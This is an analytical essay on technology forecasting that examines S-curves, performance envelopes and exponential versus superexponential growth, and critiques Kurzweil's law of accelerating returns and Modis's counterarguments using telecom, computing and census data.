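# Successive technologies, exponential envelopes and the claim of accelerating returns

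## S-curves, envelopes and kinds of growth

Three technologies have led in turn at sending messages over long cables. The electric telegraph, in use from around 1840, carried a few bits (yes-or-no signals) a second. Coaxial cable, a copper wire inside a metal sheath, carried hundreds of telephone calls at once, and from 1956 it ran under the Atlantic. By 1980, as Hecht recounts in *Birth and Growth of the Fiber-Optic Communications Industry*, coaxial cable had reached its practical limit for links between continents. So the American telephone company AT&T and its partners bet on optical fibre, a thin strand of glass that carries pulses of light, and set 1988 as the target for a first transatlantic fibre cable.

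Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, argues that successions like this one keep overall performance growing exponentially or faster, even though each technology levels off. Critics doubt that a successor must always arrive, and that forecasters can learn much about the next succession from a curve drawn through past ones.

### The S-curve

Writers in this debate call each technical approach, such as coaxial cable, a paradigm. On the usual account a paradigm improves slowly while engineers learn to make it work at all, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears some limit. Plotted against time, the path looks like a stretched letter S. The standard formula for it is the logistic function:

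y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here y is performance at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t0 is the date when y reaches half of K and climbs fastest. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

The formula follows from one assumption, that the relative growth rate is proportional to the fraction of the ceiling K still unfilled: dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K). While y is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential, as *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models* notes for populations. As y approaches K, the bracket approaches 0 and growth stops. A notable alternative to the logistic is the Gompertz curve, which also has a ceiling but whose growth rate declines from the outset.

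The ceiling is the weak point of all these curves, because early data hardly constrain it. For example, two logistic curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 can both start at 1 and at first double about once a year. After three years they reach 7.5 and 7.9, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide, but after ten years they reach 91 and 506.

*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) shows that standard fitting methods tend to put the ceiling too low, and that this bias can persist even when 30% of the curve is visible. The paper concerns adoption, meaning how many people or how much of a market a technology has reached. Adoption has an obvious ceiling because a market is only so large. S-curves of adoption are easily confused with S-curves of performance, for which it is harder to say whether there is a ceiling and where it lies.

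Pierre-François Verhulst, a nineteenth-century Belgian mathematician, devised the logistic function to describe population growth. The science magazine Nautilus reports that he estimated Belgium's maximum population at 6.6 million but distrusted the figure because it assumed that the conditions of growth would not change. Belgium's population is now more than 11 million.

### The envelope

If several paradigms serve the same purpose, a forecaster can ignore their separate S-curves and plot only the best performance available from any of them at each date. The resulting curve is the envelope. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) uses a similar definition, based on the record-breaking points for a whole field rather than the histories of single products or companies. Amaya and Magee (2008), in *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport*, likewise fitted their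 curves only to the leading systems, excluding later ones that performed worse.

Some of an envelope's smoothness comes from this construction. A record stands until something beats it, so the curve can never fall. The curve also leaves out technologies that failed. In the 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, expected buried pipes carrying very short radio waves to succeed the telephone network's microwave towers, and hollow pipes carrying laser light to come after that. Hecht records that Bell dropped the hollow light pipe in 1972 and never put the radio version into commercial service. Neither appears on a chart of records. A defender of envelopes could cite the same episode, since the experts named the wrong successor and performance kept rising anyway.

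The envelope's shape also depends on what the forecaster chooses to measure. The best coaxial system of 1975 carried 274 million bits a second but needed a repeater, a device that restores the fading signal, about every kilometre. The first fibre systems carried only 45 million bits a second, but their repeaters could be 10 kilometres apart. Fibre therefore entered the market with about a sixth of coaxial's speed, and an envelope based on speed alone would have left it out. On the usual measure for such systems, speed multiplied by repeater spacing, fibre was already about 1.6 times better.

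Amaya and Magee report that earlier work by Koh and Magee found no lasting saturation in any of fourteen performance measures covering a century or more. Each measure tracks a function across many generations of equipment, so the finding applies to envelopes and doesn't show whether individual paradigms levelled off. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* goes further and treats many reported S-curves as short stretches of a noisy exponential, which appear to level off only until more data arrive. When a curve has just flattened, no one can yet tell whether improvement has stopped for good or will resume.

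### Why forecasters use logarithmic plots

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that doubles every two years therefore rises by the same height every two years, and its graph is a straight line. If y = y0·exp(kt), then log y = log y0 + kt (with logarithms to base e), which is a line with slope k. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) shows the best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip, which has followed a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot for half a century.

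Optical fibre is another example. In *The Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990*, Alferness estimates that the capacity of a single fibre grew about a hundredfold every ten years for thirty years, doubling roughly every eighteen months. Several distinct inventions produced this growth, one after another.

A logarithmic axis removes two illusions. On an ordinary axis, an exponential seems to grow slowly and then take off, but the date of the take-off depends only on how far the graph extends. On a logarithmic axis, the exponential is a straight line. A logistic curve also loses its slow start on a logarithmic axis. It begins as a straight line and later bends towards its ceiling, so it looks like an exponential for most of its early growth.

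### Exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic growth

A line that curves upwards on a logarithmic plot shows superexponential growth, in which the doubling time shrinks. Two forms of it matter here because they have very different outcomes.

Exponential growth, y = y0·2^(t/D), has a constant doubling time D. In double exponential growth, the logarithm of y grows exponentially, so log y = a·exp(bt). Each doubling takes less time than the last, but y is still finite at every date. The simplest form of hyperbolic growth is y = C/(t* − t). As t approaches t*, the denominator approaches zero and y grows without limit, so t* is called a finite-time singularity.

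The table compares three quantities that each start at 2 and take ten years to double for the first time. The formulas are 2·2^(t/10), 2^(2^(t/10)) and 40/(20 − t).

| Kind of growth | First four doubling times (years) | Year 10 | Year 19 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 4 | 7.5 | 8 | 32 |
| Double exponential | 10, 5.8, 4.2, 3.2 | 4 | 13.3 | 16 | 65,536 |
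| Hyperbolic | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 4 | 40 | infinite | no meaningful value |

In the hyperbolic row each doubling takes half as long as the one before. More generally, let the first doubling take a time T and let each later one take a fixed fraction r of the time of the last, with r between 0 and 1. (This r is a ratio of doubling times and has nothing to do with the growth rate in the logistic formula.) The total time S for all the doublings is

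S = T + rT + r²T + r³T + …

The terms after the first are the whole series multiplied by r, so S = T + rS, and therefore S = T/(1 − r). Infinitely many doublings thus fit into a finite time. If T is ten years and r is one half, that time is twenty years, which gives the date in the table.

Shrinking doubling times alone do not produce this result. In the double exponential row, the nth doubling takes 10·log₂((n + 1)/n) years. The first n doublings together take 10·log₂(n + 1) years, which exceeds any limit for large enough n. The ratio of each doubling time to the previous one rises towards 1 (0.58, then 0.71, then 0.78).

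The date is also very sensitive to r. If T is ten years, an r of 0.9 puts the singularity a century away, 0.95 puts it two centuries away, and 1 gives plain exponential growth with no singularity. A few noisy doublings are rarely enough to tell these cases apart. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before t*, and T/(1 − r) gives the latest date for that failure rather than the date of an event.

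Real data often fit more than one kind of growth. Hecht reproduces a chart of data transmission rates since 1850 in which the slope steepens around 1980, and credits fibre with the change. The chart shows one exponential followed by a faster one. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological change, examined similar data in *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), using speed multiplied by distance from 1840 to 2015. If growth before fibre was exponential, fibre's arrival was a sudden jump worth 27 years of progress at the old rate, but if growth was double exponential all along, no jump in the record exceeds ten years' worth. AI Impacts judged the double exponential the better fit, though it has since warned that the page contains uncorrected errors.

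Amaya and Magee described the growth of wireless transmission speed with a kink, where one exponential gives way to a faster one. A single exponential fitted to the whole period from 1895 accounted for 65% of the variation in their data. Two exponentials meeting in 1979, when cellular networks were arriving, accounted for 98% of the variation before that year and 91% after it. The doubling time fell from about thirteen years to sixteen months. Some of the improvement in fit is automatic, because two exponentials have more adjustable parameters than one. The choice between a kink and a double exponential matters for forecasts, because the new growth rate is expected to hold steady after a kink but to keep rising under a double exponential.

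### Fitting the past and predicting the future

Every result in the last two paragraphs is an in-sample fit. The researchers chose a curve, adjusted its constants to match the data, and then measured how closely it matched those same data. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), on eight centuries of small arms, likewise uses goodness-of-fit statistics to pick the best of several candidate formulas. An out-of-sample test is stricter because it checks the fitted curve against data not used in the fitting, ideally data collected afterwards.

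The population of the United States provided an unusually clean test of the logistic curve. In 1919 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, of Johns Hopkins University, fitted one to the census counts from 1790 to 1910. It had a ceiling of 197.27 million people, grew fastest in about 1914, and matched every count to within about 3%. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) compared the curve with the next three censuses. It was 1.6% too high for 1920, 0.3% too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940.

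Because of the last miss, they fitted a second logistic to all the counts up to 1940, which had a lower ceiling of 184 million. It fitted the sixteen censuses better than the old curve, with a typical error of 0.88 million people compared with 1.37 million. For 1950, the new curve predicted 143.8 million and the old one 148.7 million. The census that year counted about 150.7 million, so the new curve made the worse forecast despite fitting the earlier counts better. The population soon exceeded both ceilings, passing 200 million in 1968, according to Nautilus. The 2020 census counted 331 million, while the original curve predicted 190.3 million.

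In 1930, Pearl and Reed's curve came within 0.3% of a count made twenty years after their last data point. This gave forecasters good reason to trust the curve, but it barely tested the ceiling, which later proved wrong. Those twenty years lay around the middle of the S, where a moderate error in the ceiling makes little difference. Pearl and Reed had also said that the curve would hold only while no serious change altered the circumstances of growth, and that they would compute a new curve if one did. That caution is sensible, but it lets a defender excuse any miss unless someone specifies beforehand which changes count.

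In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, plotted a handful of data points for the number of components per chip on a logarithmic scale, drew a straight line through them, and expected the trend to continue for at least ten years. Exponential growth continued for more than fifty years, but not at the rate he first projected. His 1965 line doubled every year, and in 1975 he changed the figure to every two years, which has lasted. After a decade, doubling every year gives a number 32 times as large as doubling every two years, so a forecast can be right that growth is exponential and still be badly wrong about the amount.

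Forecasters can test a method without waiting decades by hiding the later part of an old record, fitting the earlier part, and comparing the forecast with the hidden data. Wagenvoort did this with 120 historical cases of technologies spreading through their markets, and the forecasts' stated uncertainty matched their actual errors well. The ranges are wide, with a 90% interval for the world's solar power in 2050 of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year. Wagenvoort kept only series that cover a complete S-curve, so the test shows how well the method works on technologies that did level off, and a forecaster looking at a young technology does not know whether it will.

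## Kurzweil's argument, premise by premise

A forecaster who has seen only the start of a technology's growth cannot tell where it will level off. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that this matters little for a whole field, because another technology takes over when one levels off. The essay predicts that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. That figure depends on an estimate that the rate doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate reached by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years, and about half of it falls in the 2090s. The doubling therefore has to last the whole century, and Kurzweil needs a reason to expect that it will.

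### The premises

Kurzweil presents his law as a list of observations about evolution, which on his view includes technology as well as living things. The part about technology comes down to five steps:

1. Each paradigm follows an S-curve.
2. As a paradigm nears its limit, a new one takes over and begins its own S-curve.
3. Better tools speed up the making of the next tools.
4. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it.
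5. The technology's growth rate therefore rises, and it rises exponentially.

*Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004), a later restatement, gives a mechanism for the takeovers. As a paradigm matures, pressure builds for a replacement and research money goes into developing one, so the replacement is usually already in use in some niche before the old paradigm reaches its limit. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong niche in portable radios. Critics dispute whether a successor is always ready.

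Kurzweil illustrates the third step with computer design. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they used workstations that worked out many details of the next generation of computers.

S-curves and takeovers would keep growth going, but they don't determine its speed, since each successor could take longer to arrive than the last. The speed has to come from the other premises. Kurzweil uses feedback from tools to derive a constant growth rate, and growing resources to argue that this rate rises.

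### Forty-nine machines

Most of the numerical evidence comes from computing. Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by price-performance, the number of instructions per second that $1,000 would buy after adjusting for inflation. They span five paradigms:

- electromechanical calculators, like those that tabulated the 1890 US census
- machines built from relays, which are electrically operated switches
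- vacuum tubes
- separate transistors
- integrated circuits

Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. Price-performance curved upwards on a logarithmic plot, doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2000.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already drawn a similar chart with 150 machines. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) estimated a thousandfold gain over manual calculation from 1900 to 1940, a further millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, and even faster growth after that.

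These charts are good evidence that computing kept improving through several changes of technology. They are weaker evidence that the growth rate rose steadily, because that depends heavily on the machines built before the Second World War, and estimates for that period conflict. Kurzweil's fitted curve rises about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, compared with Moravec's thousandfold. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the economist William Nordhaus estimated a much smaller gain, perhaps tenfold in the entire century before the war, followed by growth averaging 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. The later *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* also reports a major break around the war. If Nordhaus is right, the record looks more like one jump to a faster exponential than a growth rate that kept rising.

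The choice of machines is also loose. An envelope requires machines with record performance, which famous machines did not necessarily have. For the 2005 version of the chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* lists sources such as online chronologies of computing and a magazine article. In a later interview with Science Friday about his 2024 book, Kurzweil called price-performance "a straight line on a logarithmic graph". This describes a plain exponential, which contradicts the fifth step.

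The S-curves, the takeovers and the rising growth rate are empirical claims. The data on the 49 machines are relevant to the takeovers and the growth rate, and Kurzweil cites his charts of communications technology as showing visible S-curves. He uses his milestone charts, which run from the first cells to the World Wide Web, to argue that the same acceleration appears over a far longer timescale, but that result depends on which milestones he chose.

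Hardly anyone would deny the loose versions of the premises about tools and resources, that computers help engineers design computers and that a successful industry attracts money. But Kurzweil needs much more exact versions, in which knowledge grows in strict proportion to computing power and resources grow exponentially. He illustrates these versions without measuring them. In *The Singularity*, a talk from the same year, Kurzweil (2001) said that his models hold "for theoretical reasons" as well as matching twentieth-century data, but those reasons are only as strong as the two assumptions.

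### Running out of resources

The standard objection to extrapolating an exponential is that a resource will run out. Kurzweil's example is rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. He replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". One is the order it has accumulated, meaning information that fits a purpose. In technology this includes the tools and designs left by earlier stages. The other is the variety of its surroundings, which he calls chaos. This variety comes from mutations and changing environments in biology, and from human ingenuity and changing markets in technology. He accepts that matter and energy limit how much computation is possible, but he doesn't expect that limit to matter for a couple of centuries.

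This is a reasonable answer about the supply of ideas, but it barely covers the money, electricity and engineers that chip makers also need and that the fourth premise requires in growing amounts. Spending on computing can grow faster than the economy for a while, but not once it makes up most of the economy.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, similarly distinguishes knowledge from physical resources. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only as the cube of time, so its physical resources cannot grow exponentially for ever. Knowledge has no such obvious limit, but Sandberg adds that there may be only so many useful facts to discover, in which case knowledge would follow a logistic curve too.

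### The model

Kurzweil's mathematical model has three quantities that change over time. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N, which he adds later, is total spending on computation. The simplest version has two assumptions:

V = C1·W

dW/dt = C2·V

C1 and C2 are constants. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power. Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W, whose solution is

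W = W0·exp(C1·C2·t)

where W0 is the knowledge at the start. This is a plain exponential with growth rate C1·C2, and V follows the same path.

However, plain exponential growth does not require this feedback. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V), so that V = exp(W). If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, without help from computers, W rises linearly and V rises exponentially. Moore's law alone is therefore not evidence for the premise about tools. If computers do all the work instead, dW/dt = exp(W), and W reaches infinity in a finite time. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and calls this conservative because innovations generally multiply one another's effects. But in Moravec's equations, multiplication combined with full feedback produces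 a singularity, so Kurzweil's assumption also keeps his model from reaching infinity in a finite time.

To make the growth rate rise, Kurzweil lets knowledge grow in proportion to spending as well:

dW/dt = C2·N·V = C1·C2·N·W

The growth rate of W is now C1·C2·N, so it changes in exact proportion to spending. Suppose spending grows exponentially at rate s, so that N = N0·exp(s·t). Then

W = W0·exp[(C1·C2·N0/s)·(exp(s·t) − 1)]

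There is an exponential inside the exponential, so this is a true double exponential.

The 2001 essay prints something else. Its final formula has the form

V = a·(b^(ct))^(dt)

and Kurzweil calls it a double exponential. But raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the formula equals a·b^(cd·t²). The logarithm of V then grows as the square of time, and the growth rate goes up by the same amount each year instead of by the same percentage. Growth is still superexponential, but much less so. Kurzweil's appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, titled *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), reworks the derivation with differential equations and gets the double exponential right.

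The slip did not affect his graph, because the curve he fitted to the data was a double exponential all along. If S is calculations per second per $1,000, the curve is

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

where the −11 only sets the units. It reproduces the doubling times he quotes fairly well, with averages of 2.8 years for 1910–1950 and 2.0 years for 1950–1966, and 1.2 years at 2000. From 2000 onwards it also counts a different kind of calculation, the simple operations of a neural network, which Kurzweil took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. By his estimate that change was worth about six years of progress. The curve reaches his figure for the human brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, for $1,000 in about 2023.

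It would have been hard to tell the two formulas apart using twentieth-century data. A curve of the printed form, with an adjustable starting date, can match the fitted curve's values for 1900, 1950 and 2000. Between those dates the two differ by at most a factor of about 1.5, which is small on a chart that covers fourteen powers of ten. By 2050, however, the double exponential is about 4,000 times higher.

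The fitted curve is also hard to reconcile with the model meant to explain it. The curve's growth rate doubles about every 57 years. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending on computation, so spending should also have doubled only every 57 years. The 2005 appendix puts resources for computation at about a trillion dollars a year, which would imply about $280 billion a year in 1900, when the industry made adding machines and census tabulators. Actual spending must have grown far faster than that, so the growth rate of computing rose much less than in proportion to spending. The model can still fit if knowledge depends only weakly on spending, but then a large increase in resources raises the growth rate only slightly, and the fourth premise gives the argument much less support.

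### How much depends on one exponent

The fourth premise is that success attracts resources. But in the model, spending follows a fixed exponential and would grow at the same pace even if computers stopped improving. Sandberg asks why spending shouldn't depend on knowledge instead. If spending N is proportional to W^a, where W is knowledge and a is positive, then dW/dt is proportional to W^(1+a), and growth is hyperbolic rather than double exponential.

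The general equation for this kind of feedback is

dW/dt = c·W^p

where p measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Let G be the growth rate at the start, which equals c·W0^(p−1). If p is exactly 1, the solution is W0·exp(G·t). For any other p, dividing both sides by W^p and integrating gives

W = W0·[1 + (1 − p)·G·t]^(1/(1−p))

When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at t* = 1/((p − 1)·G), and W becomes infinite. When p is below 1, the bracket keeps growing and W rises as a power of time. With p = 0.5, W eventually grows as t². In the table, W starts at 1 and initially grows at 7% a year.

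| p | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 200 | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6 | 20 | 64 | power law |
| 0.95 | 25 | 404 | 41,000 | power law |
| 1 | 33 | 1,097 | 1.2 million | exponential |
| 1.05 | 47 | 5,500 | 29 billion | hyperbolic, infinite in year 286 |
| 1.5 | no value | no value | no value | hyperbolic, infinite in year 29 |

After fifty years, the values in the three middle rows are within a factor of two of one another, a difference that uneven data could easily hide. After two centuries, the value in the 1.05 row is about 700,000 times the value in the 0.95 row.

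Economists had encountered the same problem before Kurzweil wrote. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, applied the equation to capital, the stock of machines and buildings that an economy accumulates by investing part of its output. With an exponent of 1.05, raising capital by 20% raises output by a little over 21%, an effect Solow thought might be too small to detect. Yet with that exponent, a country that invests a tenth of its output would reach infinite output in about 200 years. With an exponent slightly below 1, growth from accumulating capital alone fades. Solow concluded that an exponent of exactly 1 was not a credible assumption.

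Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, show that with an exponent below 1, knowledge can still grow without limit as a power of time even if the number of researchers stays constant. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, the growth of knowledge settles into an exponential. The same happens in Kurzweil's model if W^p replaces W. With spending growing at rate s, the growth rate of knowledge rises along a logistic curve towards s/(1 − p). Knowledge can therefore seem to follow a double exponential for a long time before its growth rate levels off. For the double exponential to last, Kurzweil needs p to be exactly 1 while spending grows exponentially. Groth and colleagues mention that combination in a footnote and call the ever-increasing growth rate it produces implausible.

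Kurzweil concedes in his 2005 appendix that any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity. He rejects such exponents because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far match a double exponential. But the argument from finite matter would also rule out a double exponential, which eventually exceeds any finite limit, though later. Sandberg points out that a formula with a singularity can still describe growth well until other factors intervene, so an impossible endpoint is no reason to discard it.

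The appendix offers dW/dt = W + W·ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm, instead of a larger exponent. The extra term comes from Kurzweil's suggestion that each user of a network with n members gains in proportion to the logarithm of n, so the whole network's value grows as n·log n. The equation yields a double exponential without outside growth in spending. But Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found equations of this type just as sensitive to small changes. Moravec wrote the growth rate as 1 + ln W, which gives the same equation, and then raised that expression to a power. The result is a double exponential when the power is exactly 1, but any higher power, even 1.1, produces a singularity again.

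## When S-curves add up to an exponential

Kurzweil's equations contain no S-curves. Knowledge and computing power grow smoothly in them, and no paradigm levels off or gives way to a successor. The equations therefore cannot explain why a chain of S-curves should add up to an exponential, and simple arithmetic shows that it need not.

### Five technologies in a row

Suppose five technologies serve the same purpose one after another. Each follows an S-curve and nears its ceiling before the next one overtakes it. The four arrangements below differ only in the ceiling heights and the dates when the technologies level off. The third column gives the average doubling time of the record in each of the four gaps between those dates.

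| Ceilings | Years of levelling off | Doubling times (years) | Shape of the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10; 100; 1,000; 10,000; 100,000 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | exponential |
| 10; 20; 30; 40; 50 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 10, 17, 24, 31 | straight line on an ordinary axis |
| 10; 100; 1,000; 10,000; 100,000 | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 | 3.0, 6.0, 12, 24 | slowing growth (a power law) |
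| 10; 100; 1,000; 10,000; 100,000 | 10, 20, 25, 27.5, 28.75 | 3.0, 1.5, 0.75, 0.38 | superexponential |

If the gaps in the last row kept halving, they would add up to a finite time, and infinitely many technologies would arrive before year 30. A quantity whose doubling time keeps halving reaches a finite-time singularity for the same reason.

All four shapes follow from one formula. If each new ceiling is h times the old one and arrives after a gap of Δ years, the envelope's average growth rate over that gap is

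growth rate = ln h / Δ

The steepness of the individual S-curves does not affect the trend. If every technology reached its ceiling on the day it went on sale, the table would be the same. The S-shape affects only the bumps between one ceiling and the next. With tenfold steps, those bumps never take the record more than a factor of ten from the trend line, which is hardly noticeable on a chart like Kurzweil's that covers fourteen powers of ten.

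The S-shape gives no reason to expect a successor to arrive on time, or to be ten times better rather than twice as good. If each technology is h times better than the last and arrives Δ years after it, exponential growth requires something to hold ln h / Δ constant, and superexponential growth requires something to keep raising it. A hundredfold step after twenty years gives the same average growth rate as a tenfold step after ten.

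### Records that cannot fall

An envelope can never fall, and it will rise even when nobody learns anything. If engineers produce designs at random from the same pool of possible designs, the nth design has a 1/n chance of being the best yet. A hundred designs will therefore set 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 records on average, or about five.

Record-breaking designs become rarer as time passes, unless engineers produce designs faster. Suppose the total number of designs doubles every decade, and the chance of a design performing better than x is proportional to 1/x, so that very good designs are rare but always possible. The typical record then doubles every decade too, which makes the envelope an exponential caused only by growing effort.

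Real engineers learn from earlier designs, so this does not explain how computers improved. But it shows that a steady climb is weak evidence for Kurzweil's premise that better tools make the next tools faster to build, because a growing number of attempts can produce the same climb. An envelope's rate and flat stretches are its informative features, and a trend line drawn through several decades hides the flat stretches.

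### How single technologies improve

The usual account is that a new technology starts worse than the old one, improves along an S-curve, overtakes it once and stays ahead. Sood and Tellis examined this account in *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004), using performance data for 23 technologies. In 2005 they settled on a definition that makes the account testable, in which a technology is a platform that rests on a single scientific principle. Incandescent bulbs and light-emitting diodes are therefore different technologies, while a better filament is an improvement within one.

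*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) applied that definition to seven markets, including lighting, computer memory, printers and painkillers. It followed all 36 platform technologies ever sold in those markets, for about fifty years each on average. Including them all avoids the bias of an envelope, which leaves out the failures. About 47% of the technologies entered the market below the leader on the main measure of performance, and 55% overtook a leader or its makers at some point. Only six of the 36 followed the standard story of starting below the leader and then overtaking it.

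In four cases, a technology that had lost the lead later regained it. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years while arc-discharge lamps passed them, then improved so much after almost two decades that they led again. An observer during that pause could easily have mistaken it for a permanent limit. Most of the 36 technologies improved in spurts separated by long pauses, and Sood and Tellis conclude from the plotted histories that most did not follow S-curves.

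One of their findings does favour Kurzweil's claim that a successor often develops in a niche before it takes over. New technologies almost always offered some new advantage that appealed to a niche, as liquid-crystal screens did by being compact.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, then tested several formulas out of sample on 25 technologies from six markets. They hid the last five years of each record and used the formulas to predict them. The exponential had a median error of 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, and the logistic 0.27. Assuming no change gave 0.24, an error of roughly a quarter. The researchers' own model, in which performance stays flat for a while and then jumps, did best at 0.20.

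This is a poor result for both standard curves, although the test favours flat lines in two ways. Five years is short when improvements are far apart, and incandescent lamps went about twenty years between improvements on average. The data also record the best product sold so far, so the method partly causes the steps and pauses. The logistic's advantage over the exponential offers some support for the idea that single technologies slow down, but it disappeared when the researchers let the formulas include other facts, such as the number of competing technologies.

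Sood and colleagues also found that newer technologies improved in larger steps with shorter waits between them, as Kurzweil would expect. But four of the five pre-1930 technologies in their sample are lamps or batteries, whereas most of the later ones store, print, display or transmit data. The difference may therefore reflect the kind of technology as much as its date.

Sood and Tellis find that performance improves in steps, but *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) reports that performance within a technological domain usually grows exponentially, at rates from 3% to 65% a year. The two findings are compatible if each step is small compared with the total improvement, because the steps then look like a smooth curve over a long period. The range of rates matters more for Kurzweil's argument. Performance takes about 23 years to double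 at 3% a year and less than a year and a half at 65%, and a shape that supposedly belongs to every technology cannot account for that difference.

### Modis's larger S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, accepts Kurzweil's S-curves but uses them to argue against him. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve. If a chain of S-curves produces an exponential envelope, the envelope is also the early part of a larger S-curve and must eventually bend.

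Modis's 1994 paper, *Fractal aspects of natural growth*, shows how a large S-curve can be made up of smaller ones. In this scheme the steps are largest and last longest around the middle of the large curve, and become smaller and shorter towards its end. Modis therefore treats shrinking product life cycles as a sign of exhaustion. When life cycles have fallen to 30% of the longest one, the technology as a whole has reached about 87% of its ceiling. Kurzweil, by contrast, treats shrinking intervals between paradigms as a sign of acceleration. The growth-rate formula allows for both patterns. Shorter intervals mean faster growth if each step still multiplies performance by as much as the last, but slower growth if the steps shrink quickly enough.

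Modis applied the life-cycle method to Microsoft's Windows operating systems. Windows XP had lasted longest before a new version replaced it, so he took it as the midpoint of the curve. The next two versions lasted little more than half as long, and Modis concluded that Windows would be between 69% and 80% exhausted by 2012. But Windows 10, released in 2015, went more than six years without a successor, about a year longer than XP, so XP was not the midpoint.

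As examples of small S-curves inside a large one, Modis cites other researchers' work on the discovery of the stable chemical elements and the spread of Italian railways. Both have an obvious ceiling, because the number of stable elements and the area of Italy are limited. His own example in the 1994 paper is the computer sales of a single company, Digital Equipment Corporation. These cases are weak evidence that computing performance has a ceiling anywhere near its present level. Modis (2007) also recounts suggesting to Cesare Marchetti, a veteran user of logistic curves, that anything that grows will fit one. Marchetti replied, "Anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." Modis took this as a provocation and answered that it takes more than a fit to establish a natural law.

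The general argument is still hard to dispute for any physical quantity, but it leaves open whether the bend comes in ten years or in a thousand. To narrow this down, Modis argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* that only a seven- to tenfold increase can remain after the "knee" of an exponential, the point at which growth begins to look explosive.

The reasoning starts from the gap between an S-curve and the exponential that it resembles early on. If p is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, the exponential is higher than the S-curve by a proportion

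gap = p / (1 − p)

At 13% of the ceiling, the gap between the S-curve and an exponential is 15%, which Modis considers too large to overlook. So if growth still looks exponential, performance must be below about 13% of its ceiling and can still grow at least sevenfold. The maximum of tenfold comes from a separate assumption, that nothing below 10% of its final size can affect society very seriously. Modis supports this assumption by analogy with a tree seedling, which a rabbit can still eat.

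That assumption is weak, because a technology's effect on society depends on what people can do with it now, not on the level it may reach later. Without the assumption, the remaining growth could be a millionfold. Modis's forecast for computer chips also proved too low. He allowed for less than an eightfold increase in transistors per microprocessor from 2012, when a leading Intel processor had about 3 billion. That implies a limit of roughly 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max, a single chip from 2021 that combines a processor with graphics circuits, has 57 billion.

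### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

The gap formula also shows why such forecasts go wrong. When a technology is at 1% of its ceiling, the S-curve and its exponential differ by only 1%, and data on technology are rarely precise enough to detect that difference. If measurements scatter by a factor of two, the gap stays smaller than the scatter until the technology is halfway to its ceiling.

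In practice the problem is worse, because a forecaster also has to estimate the exponential from the data, and a slightly lower growth rate can hide the beginning of the bend. In Modis's own data on total American oil production, for example, an exponential fitted the years from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did, although production had already reached around 20% of the S-curve's ceiling by 1951.

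In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Debecker and Modis fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to study the uncertainty in such fits. Their rule of thumb for the size of the error applies only when the data cover at least half of the curve. Nobody knows whether the envelopes that Kurzweil's critics and defenders are arguing about meet that condition.

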